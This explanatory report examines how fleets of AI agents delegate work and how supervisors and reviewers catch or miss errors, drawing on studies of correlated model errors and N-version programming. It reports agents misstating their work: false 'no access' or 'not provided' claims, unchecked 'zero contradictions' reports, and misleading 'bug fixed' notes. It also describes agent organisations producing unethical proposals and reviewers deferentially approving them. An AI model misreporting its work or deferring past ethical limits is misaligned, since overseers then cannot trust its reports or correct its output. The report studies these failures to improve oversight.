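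Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies or individuals. In the organisations, managers, specialists and "interns" exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The lone agent received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion between them. AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

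The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which patients to treat for possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. A project manager split the work among coding agents, who approved one another's changes. The researchers scored these programs by running them.

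On average, the organisations scored higher than lone agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from lending and noted that its most profitable customers included poor households and some minority communities. A lone agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organisation suggested finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

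On the consultancy tasks, lone agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics overall. About a fifth of that gap came from refusals, because lone agents refused more often and a refusal gets a nearly perfect score. After the researchers removed every refusal, lone agents still scored 2.27 points higher.

The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. The raters had to ignore cautious wording and judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organisations' proposals 0.38 and lone agents' proposals 0.72, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large. The raters were paid online workers with no special training in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so it isn't known how much they would have agreed with one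 another.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two causes. The first was that splitting a task narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents working on a financial projection or a web search usually just did their part. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the project's documentation that the program should minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. As a result, 88% of the top 50 recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for a lone agent's program. The original request set a limit of 5%, which the organisation's documentation had relaxed to 20%.

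The second cause was that agents who noticed a problem did not stop the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then dropped the senders from later messages. In the software team, agents were too deferential. One coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

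Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on reading transcripts. The researchers did not test them by, for example, giving some agents narrow roles and others broad ones while keeping everything else the same. A manager who divides the work badly cannot be the whole explanation either, because the gap changed little when the researchers varied the consultancy's structure across 90 organisations, including some with no hierarchy.

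### Where the gap shrank or did not appear

The gap was much smaller when Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, using scores from 0 to 1. In the consultancy tasks, organisations of Opus 4.1 had scored 0.483 lower on ethics than lone agents. With Opus 4.5, the gap was 0.045. In the sepsis task, the gap fell from 0.154 to 0.007. Lone agents' ethics scores hardly changed between the two models in these settings, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the organisations scored higher.

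This is good evidence that dividing labour doesn't always cause the loss. A model that accounts for ethical limits even when its own task is narrow could prevent most of it. But the organisations' business advantage also fell, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. Some of the earlier advantage probably came from proposals that a more careful model would not make.

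In the news task, the gap did not shrink. Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of lone agents and organisations by about the same amount, 0.21, so the organisations remained 0.142 behind. They still scored higher than a lone Opus 4.1 agent, which might satisfy a company that cares only about the final result, but a company that tests only a single agent would overestimate how well the fleet will behave. Averages can also hide rare failures. In two of the consultancy tasks, about a car factory and an election, a few organisations of Opus 4.5 still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

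The GPT models showed little or no gap, partly because lone GPT-4.1 agents already made unethical proposals, which left organisations little room to do worse. Anthropic's principles may also be the wrong standard for OpenAI's models, so the researchers graded them again using a rubric based on OpenAI's own published rules, and again found differences in only some tasks. Lone agents scored 1.4 points higher in the lending task and 0.3 points higher in one about valuing a company. GPT-5-mini organisations did worse than lone agents on business goals, often because the agents failed to send emails or got the format wrong, so they are a poor test of whether ethical limits survive delegation.

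Claude Sonnet 4, an older and smaller model, did show a gap, though it was clearest in separate runs whose prompts told the agents to ignore ethics. All these models are at least a year old, and the gap could differ in size and direction for the models companies use now. Still, the results show that testing a model alone is not enough to predict how a group of its copies will behave.

### Work done twice or not at all

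Orchestrators also decide how many workers a job needs. Anthropic reports that early versions of its lead agent sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. The engineers added rules: one agent for finding a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a programmer's account of restructuring one piece of software with four workers, describes a smaller version of the problem. Each extra worker repeated some of the work, and the orchestrator had to reconcile results that arrived out of order.

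In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight recent models delegate. They marked 89 of 166 office tasks as worth delegating and the other 77 as better for one agent. For the 89, they also wrote down which parts should go to which kind of worker. Their overall score combines how closely a model followed these plans with its success, speed and cost compared with working alone. A model that followed every plan and did as well as a lone agent would score 50%. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 24.6%. Some of the shortfall may reflect sensible plans the researchers had not thought of, so the score does not mean the models delegated badly three-quarters of the time.

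The comparison with lone agents doesn't depend on those plans. Most of the open-weight models succeeded more often and finished faster when they could delegate, though at a higher cost. The two closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse with delegation. In the cases that Ding and colleagues examined, delegation helped when the parts could run at the same time, or when it kept long search results out of the main agent's memory. It wasted money when the delegated work was unnecessary, repeated or unverified.

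Delegation can work well on tasks that divide naturally. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with several workers did 90.2% better than a lone agent using the lead agent's model. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which can be split up by company. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain comes from doing more work.

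Missing work is harder to notice than repeated work, because no worker hands in a result for it. If the orchestrator in the date example lists only 99 services, it can receive 99 correct reports and consider the job done. Someone has to compare its list with a separate inventory to notice the gap. But removing the orchestrator can also leave gaps. Lin recalls in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when all of Cursor's agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the hard problems until the engineers separated planners from workers.

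### Parts that are right but do not fit

Suppose the billing service sends dates to the payroll service. The billing worker changes its service to send dates in the format 2026-04-03. The payroll worker, in its own copy of the code, adds a step that converts billing's old dates to the new format. Each change works with the old version of the other service, and each passes its tests. When the company installs both, payroll tries to convert dates that are already in the new format and fails.

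Heng studied this kind of failure in teams that shared a budget of 20 commands. Each team had a planner, an agent that ran commands and an agent that checked the results. In all five ordinary runs, the team went over budget, using between 57 and 72 commands. Each command had a reason, but no agent was responsible for the total. Showing the agents a live count reduced the typical number from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When the software refused the 21st command, no team could exceed the limit, and the teams made no less progress on the task. Giving two of the agents fixed allowances of 14 and 6 also worked.

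A fleet can also fail when every pair of agents agrees. In one of Heng's examples, three agents record the length of the same beam in different units. The first converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. The second converts that to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40. The third converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016. The second agent's result looks plausible by itself, and the small error becomes obvious only when someone compares the final length with the original.

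To see how often agents produce such conflicts, Heng had them match terms from different databases about academic conferences. A chain of matches can equate two separate terms in one database, even though each match looks reasonable. A single agent that saw everything left no such conflict in 40 tasks. When each agent saw only one pair of databases, 9 of the 40 combined results contained one. Checking each pair separately found none of these conflicts, but checking the whole network found all nine. To resolve them, every agent involved in a conflict dropped its own match, which removed 47 matches when one per conflict would have been enough.

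An orchestrator is well placed to catch conflicts like these, but only if it has the relevant details. The billing and payroll workers could both truthfully report that they had converted their dates and passed their tests. An orchestrator that reads only those summaries cannot tell whether the services will work together, because it doesn't know which format billing sends and which format payroll expects. Heng shows that checking each worker against the orchestrator is enough if the orchestrator holds all the information the workers share and they coordinate only through it. The experiments are small, with five runs per condition in the budget test and a single model in both the budget and matching tests. But the conflict between billing and payroll would arise however capable the workers were, as long as neither could see the other's change.

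Cursor accepts some conflicts and lets the agents fix them afterwards. Lin reports that requiring every change to be fully correct slowed the whole fleet, because many agents rushed to fix the same small error. With a looser rule, the error rate stayed low and steady, although Lin suggests a final round of fixes before release. In one run, the agents badly broke the browser's code by splitting it into many separate packages, but got it close to working again within days. Software suits this approach unusually well, because code that doesn't fit together often fails to build or run. A date that has changed from 3 April to 4 March causes no such failure, so nothing may prompt the agents to fix it.

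## What a supervisor catches and misses when it checks the work

A swapped date does not stop the code from running, so the company relies on a supervisor to find it. The supervisor's usefulness depends on its *detection rate*, the share of wrong results it catches.

### How much a check can remove

Suppose ten workers each convert one service, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. Without a check, the chance that at least one service is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Now add a reviewer that catches 80% of the wrong changes and has them put right. Each service then has only a 1% chance of going live with an error, and the chance that any of the ten does so falls to just under 10%. In general, if *n* is the number of parts, *p* the chance that a part is wrong and *d* the detection rate, the chance that at least one error survives is

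1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives this formula and shows that when errors are rare, a check multiplies the risk by about 1 − *d*. A reviewer that catches half of the errors roughly halves the risk, and one that catches 80% cuts it to about a fifth. The table keeps the error rate at 5% per service and varies the reviewer and the fleet size.

| Detection rate | Chance that an error survives, 10 services | Chance that an error survives, 100 services |
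|---|---|---|
| No check | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 22% | 92% |
| 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5% |

A reviewer that does well in a small trial can therefore be inadequate for a large fleet. It would have to catch about 98% of the errors to bring the risk for 100 services down to 10%.

The formula assumes that workers err independently, that one surviving error spoils the whole result, and that *d* is the same for every error. It also assumes that every error the reviewer catches gets fixed, which is optimistic, since Nilayam and colleagues found that agents often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. If workers fixed only half of the rejected changes and nobody checked the new versions, the risk for ten services would be 26% instead of 10%.

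The assumption of a constant *d* matters most when the company considers adding a second check. Two reviewers that each miss a random 20% of errors would together miss only 4%, and the risk for ten services would drop to 2%. But suppose a fifth of the errors are swapped days and months, and the reviewer misses all of those but catches every change that breaks the code. Its detection rate is still 80%, but a second reviewer of the same kind would catch nothing more because only swaps are left. The next section covers the extreme case, in which supervisors share the worker's error.

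### What cross-checking achieved in controlled tests

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of checks across a wide range of tasks. The 2026 revision of their study covers 260 configurations, which combine up to nine models with six sets of tasks and five arrangements (a lone agent and the four kinds of fleet described earlier). Every system had the same total budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a fleet could not win simply by doing more work, and its coordination used up part of that budget.

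Agents that checked one another's output, through an orchestrator or in discussion, had a factual error rate on average 22.7% lower than a lone agent's. The reduction was largest on financial analysis, at 31.4%, where answers are structured figures that are easier to verify. Unconnected workers, which had no checks, made 4.6% more errors than a lone agent.

By these figures, the fleets with cross-checks made about a quarter fewer errors than the fleet without them. If the reviewer in the date example removed only a quarter of the errors, the risk for ten services would fall from 40% to about 32%. The comparison is rough, because the fleets differ in more than their checks and the models date from 2025. Still, it suggests that a company should measure how many errors its reviewer removes before counting on 80%.

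Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by kind:

| Kind of error | Lone agent | Unconnected workers | Central orchestrator | Peers in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Numbers drifting through rounding or conversion | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
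| Misunderstandings between agents | None | None | 1.8% | 3.2% |

An orchestrator helped most with omissions, presumably because it sees several workers' results and can notice what one left out. It helped much less with numbers, and Singh and Pawar's reports had the same weakness. The hybrid arrangement had more numerical drift than a lone agent (26.4%) and by far the most misunderstandings (12.4%).

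Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks. Across all tasks, a lone agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, a fleet with a central orchestrator 46.3%, and unconnected workers 37.0%. Dividing the work lowered the success rate, and on average the orchestrator only made up for that loss. These averages combine the large gains on financial analysis with the large losses on Minecraft planning.

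The study's firmest result is that extra agents usually stopped helping once a lone agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks in a set. A check then has fewer errors to remove, but coordinating the agents takes just as much work.

Fleets with an orchestrator also outperformed unconnected workers in a small test with newer models. On questions that require browsing many web pages, fleets with an orchestrator scored 48% with GPT-5.2, compared with 35% for unconnected workers. The scores were 44% and 40% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 48% and 36% with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

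Kim and colleagues found that fleets did slightly better on the browsing questions with a strong model as the workers and a weak one as the orchestrator than with the roles reversed. This held for all three developers whose models they tested: 21% against 19% for OpenAI, 42% against 37% for Anthropic and 23% against 18% for Google. Gaps this small on 100 questions aren't conclusive, but they don't support the idea that a company can make up for cheaper, weaker workers by putting its best model in charge.

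### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The best-known figures from this study are its "error amplification" factors, 17.2 for unconnected workers and 4.4 for a fleet with an orchestrator. People often take them to mean that unconnected workers fail 17 times as often as a lone agent. Banu cites an earlier version of the study, which had 180 configurations. Banu also describes the factors as ratios of failure rates, but warns against putting them into the formula above.

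The factors come from an analysis of the tokens in the traces, and they estimate how much extra computation the agents' coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because the lone agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so even a fleet that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues define a separate factor for failed tasks, the fleet's failure rate divided by the lone agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for unconnected workers and 1.01 for a central orchestrator.

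The trace factor did not significantly predict success by itself either (*p* = 0.66) in a statistical model that also included each system's efficiency, coordination overhead and other measures. A high factor seemed to go with lower success on tasks that a lone agent already did well (*p* = 0.022), but that result is not significant after correcting for the 19 effects tested.

This is weak evidence that spreading errors do no harm. Each arrangement has just one value of the trace factor for all six sets of tasks, so the analysis can hardly separate the factor's effect from the other differences between the arrangements. The success rates are a better guide. They are lower when workers' results go unchecked, but by far less than a factor of 17.

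### Why a second answer helps

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, deliberately made one agent faulty and measured how well the others still performed, whereas Kim and colleagues counted errors that arose on their own. They tested six existing systems: two chains, two flat groups in which all agents talk to each other, and two hierarchies. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation and judging other models' answers.

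The researchers created the faults without warning the other agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages after it wrote them, changing a fifth of the lines by default.

Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat groups and 23.7% in the chains. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and with both kinds of fault. The size of the hierarchies' advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives different figures for their drop in performance, 12.1% with one kind of fault and 9.2% with the other.

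However, the top agent in these hierarchies also received several versions of the same work, and Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to this. In one hierarchy, two agents debated and a third judged, so when one debater was faulty, the judge still had an answer from the other. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code.

In the date example, each service has one worker, so the orchestrator receives only one version of each change. The result for the hierarchies is therefore a poor guide to a fleet that divides its work without duplicating it. To get similar protection, the company could assign two workers to each service and compare their changes, at about twice the cost. The comparison would reveal a mistake made by one worker, but not a misreading that both share.

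In the experiments, the detection rate also depended heavily on the error. Most of the systems coped better with code that broke the rules of the programming language than with code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as starting a count at 1 instead of 0. In three systems, performance improved when the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a faulty message from 40% to 60%, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. In one case, an agent asked for a planted error to be corrected, and the rewrite also fixed a bug that was already there.

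A worker's description of its work can make a reviewer less likely to catch its errors. In one example, an agent pointed out a bug in a short program. When the same faulty code came back with a comment that the bug was fixed, the agent praised it and moved on. Such comments could mislead all six systems. In the date example, a handoff note with the words "confirmed that the day comes first" could have the same effect on a reviewer. This is one more reason to have at least one reviewer check the work without seeing the worker's explanations.

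Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on programming tasks: instructing every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an agent to read and correct every message. A chain of three agents scored 76.2 when none was faulty and between 40.9 and 43.3 when one was. Using both remedies together raised the score to between 73.8 and 75.0.

That striking recovery is consistent with Singh and Pawar's finding that checks at every handoff work far better than a single check at the end. But the researchers tried the remedies on only two systems, and reading every message in a large fleet would take a lot of work.

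### Checks that are missing or superficial

A detection rate also depends on how the reviewer checks the work. The breakdown of failures that Meiklejohn describes comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley study that became the standard reference on the subject. Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and defined 14 kinds of failure. After agreeing with human experts on 94% of labels in a test, a language model then labelled 1,642 traces.

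Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the failures, and checks that gave the wrong result accounted for another 9.1%. One team of agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed its reviews but did not follow the rules of chess. Many reviewers only checked whether code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, even when told to check thoroughly. When Cemri and colleagues gave one system an additional check against the task's overall goal, its success rate on a set of fairly simple programs rose by 15.6%.

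The reviewer in the date example could likewise confirm that the code builds, the tests pass and every date has the form 2026-04-03, and still accept a date with the day and month swapped.

The Berkeley traces mostly come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages are out of date. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, and defined 20 kinds of failure. The agents worked for different people or companies and had private files, so they were not a single fleet, but some of the scenarios were cooperative. In the legal ones, for example, a lead agent had to put together a document with help from specialists.

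The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about files and websites without checking them. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the four pages itself.

Agents checked facts only when the software forced them to. In one task, a program compared two sets of results and rejected them because the numbers did not match. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated labels, so they may have missed a few exceptions. They also studied what agents do unprompted, and a reviewer explicitly told to open the sources would probably do better. But a company can't expect an orchestrator to act as a reviewer without giving it that job.

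### Errors that agents notice but do not correct

Catching an error has no effect unless it leads to action. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a merchant told a shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The agent noted that this contradicted a warehouse list showing units available, but still gave up on the purchase. In another, a security agent marked a software package as one to block, but the release agent, which had its own instructions, shipped it anyway. The security agent could send a message but could not stop the release. The deferential reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study are a related case.

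In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one, to find what separates groups that recover from groups that do not. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, and answered questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics.

Mistakes were common in both successful and failed debates. About 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error, and reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group. But a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

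Counting how the groups' answers changed avoids that problem. Groups whose majority started out wrong ended up right about a third of the time, while those whose majority started out right ended up wrong about 9% of the time. Discussion was therefore more likely to correct a wrong majority than to mislead a right one, but most wrong majorities stayed wrong. Agents in the minority with the right answer lost the argument in 13.5% of debates and won it in 5.8%.

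Adding a supervisor did not change the overall failure rate, though the groups switched back and forth between answers less often. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' experiments, where hierarchies did well. One explanation is that all the agents in a debate answer the same question, so even a group without a supervisor has several answers to compare. The chains in those experiments had only one, which gave the hierarchies a larger advantage over them.

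Access to evidence made a much larger difference. On questions that require facts from several documents, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This fits Heng's experiment, in which neither longer reasoning nor a second agent could make up for a missing fact. A company with a limited budget might therefore benefit more from giving its reviewer access to the billing records than from adding another layer of supervisors.

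### What the reports leave out

Even a careful supervisor depends on its workers' reports to decide what to check. Suppose 10 of the 100 workers could not tell what the old dates meant and guessed, and five of them guessed wrong. The orchestrator has time to examine ten services in detail. If the workers report their guesses, it can examine those ten services and find all five errors. If every worker reports only that it converted the dates and that the tests passed, the orchestrator has to choose services at random, and its ten checks will find half an error on average.

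Banu expresses this loss with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *S* be everything the sender has seen and done, *m* the message it passes on, and *r* the result that the next agent needs. Then

I(*m*; *r*) ≤ I(*S*; *r*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The two sides are equal only if the message keeps everything in *S* that bears on the result. As in Heng's experiment, longer reasoning cannot recover what is missing.

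The inequality limits what a perfect reader could learn. A real model may learn more from a short report than from a 15,000-line trace, so sending the orchestrator everything isn't necessarily better. The theorem also doesn't establish how often real summaries omit doubts. A simple precaution is to require a separate entry in each report for guesses and unresolved questions, as Cursor does when it asks workers to list their concerns.

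Sometimes a worker has a crucial fact and never passes it on. In one of the Berkeley traces, an agent that handled a phone service had information on the required username format but did not share it with its supervisor. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues attribute only 0.85% of failures to withheld information. That figure may be too low, because they warn that missing information can look much the same whether an agent withheld it, forgot it or ignored another agent that supplied it. Another 6.8% of failures came from agents that went ahead on a wrong assumption when they should have requested clarification.

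Newer models also report things as missing when they are not. One agent that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied could fetch web pages from the command line, but it reported that it had no access because its browser tool was switched off. When an agent wrongly reports a lack of access, the others tend to accept it and stop trying. In a legal scenario, the lead agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" without ever contacting the colleague who had it.

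Lead agents also often handed in their work before colleagues had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. A program can easily catch this by counting the replies. The false "not provided" is harder to catch because it makes the lead agent seem careful about the limits of its evidence. To discover that nobody had asked, a reviewer would need the message record or a list of which agent holds which files.

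## Why supervisors and workers make the same mistakes

A supervisor with every record it needs can still accept a date with the day and month swapped, because it misreads 03/04/2026 the same way the worker did. Supervision is weaker when the two are often wrong about the same cases.

### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose a worker converts 10,000 ambiguous dates and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer reads each original date without seeing the worker's answer, gets 5% wrong, and flags every date where the two readings differ. Each date can mean only one of two days, so if both models misread it, they agree and the reviewer doesn't flag the date. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim.

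To calculate how often it happens, let *E*₁ be 1 when the worker is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *E*₂ do the same for the reviewer. Their averages are the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is that average minus *p*₁*p*₂, and their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

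false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the example, the worker makes 1,000 errors:

| Correlation of errors | Dates both models misread | Worker's errors the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 500 | 50% |

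The overlap stops at 500 because the worker and reviewer cannot share more errors than the more accurate of the two makes. A reviewer that is right about 95% of dates may catch only half of the worker's mistakes. Testing the reviewer alone gives a company its error rate, *p*₂, but the detection rate also depends on ρ, the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the worker's.

### Why independent teams fail on the same inputs

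Software engineers encountered the problem of shared errors long before language models, in a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says people are experimenting with it again because language models have reduced the cost of writing code. The technique relied on the assumption that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

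Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why that is unlikely. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

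chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so on almost any real task the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and each of two programs fails on 1% of the easy inputs and half of the hard ones. Suppose also that, within each group, the programs fail independently. Each program then fails on 5.9% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on about 35 of every 10,000. Instead, both fail on about 251, roughly seven times as many, and nearly all of these are hard inputs. Their failures have a correlation of 0.39 only because both programs do badly on the same kind of input.

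For copies of one model, θ(*x*) is the chance that a new run gets *x* wrong. If the model always reads 03/04 as March 4 when the date means April 3, θ is 1 for that date, and a second copy will make the same mistake. If the model's reading varies between runs, a second copy may get the date right.

Small differences in the input can also help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computer systems that ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The systems survived 82% of software failures because the machines were rarely in exactly the same state. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers slightly changed an input that had made a program fail, then ran the program again. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Rewording a question for the reviewer might therefore prevent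 it from repeating a worker's error, but a company could not count on it.

Using different development methods can reduce shared failures further. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions that teams develop in different ways. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If a different tenth of the inputs were hard for the second method in the example, the two programs would fail together on only 11 of 10,000 inputs, fewer than if their failures were independent.

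A second method with different weaknesses is therefore more valuable than a second team. In the date example, a conventional program could check whether sorting the invoices by converted date puts them in the same order as their invoice numbers. Gaps in the numbering would cause it trouble, but ambiguous dates such as 03/04 would be no harder for it to check than other dates.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

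Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

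The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those tests. If that pair had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

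Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked the same case when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and ordinary tests may remove individual slips and leave misunderstandings that many people share.

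The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, that students had written them without a rigorous process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a better process would have removed most of the faults and that their own experiments had produced different results.

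*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the experiment's programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies that reported failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted the experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. The reply also cites a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. The results of that project also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

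Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, but their claim was narrow. They showed that independence failed for one problem, and they did not conclude that extra versions were useless. In their data, a single program failed on about 0.07% of tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 0.004%. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

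The argument over how much extra versions help continued. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the critics. Aircraft makers also disagreed. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used different versions of software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations with system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. The same trade-off arises in an AI fleet when information is withheld from a reviewer to keep its judgement independent.

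### Do language models share errors?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

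Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If they erred independently, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so we would expect them to agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models gave to each option. When they compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

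Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

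Researchers found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the models were related. A company that buys its reviewer and its workers from different suppliers might therefore still get models that make almost exactly the same mistakes.

Other things could inflate these figures. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would pick the same ones more often than chance. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real errors. However, Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend.

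Better models can leave fewer errors undetected even when the worker and reviewer make more similar mistakes, but the review may become less useful. Suppose a worker and a reviewer each get 20% of cases wrong, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. They are both wrong on 8.8% of cases, and the reviewer catches 56% of the worker's mistakes. If a newer worker and reviewer each get 5% wrong, with a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong on only 3.1% of cases, but the reviewer catches only 38% of the worker's mistakes.

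In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 forecasting questions that had already been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

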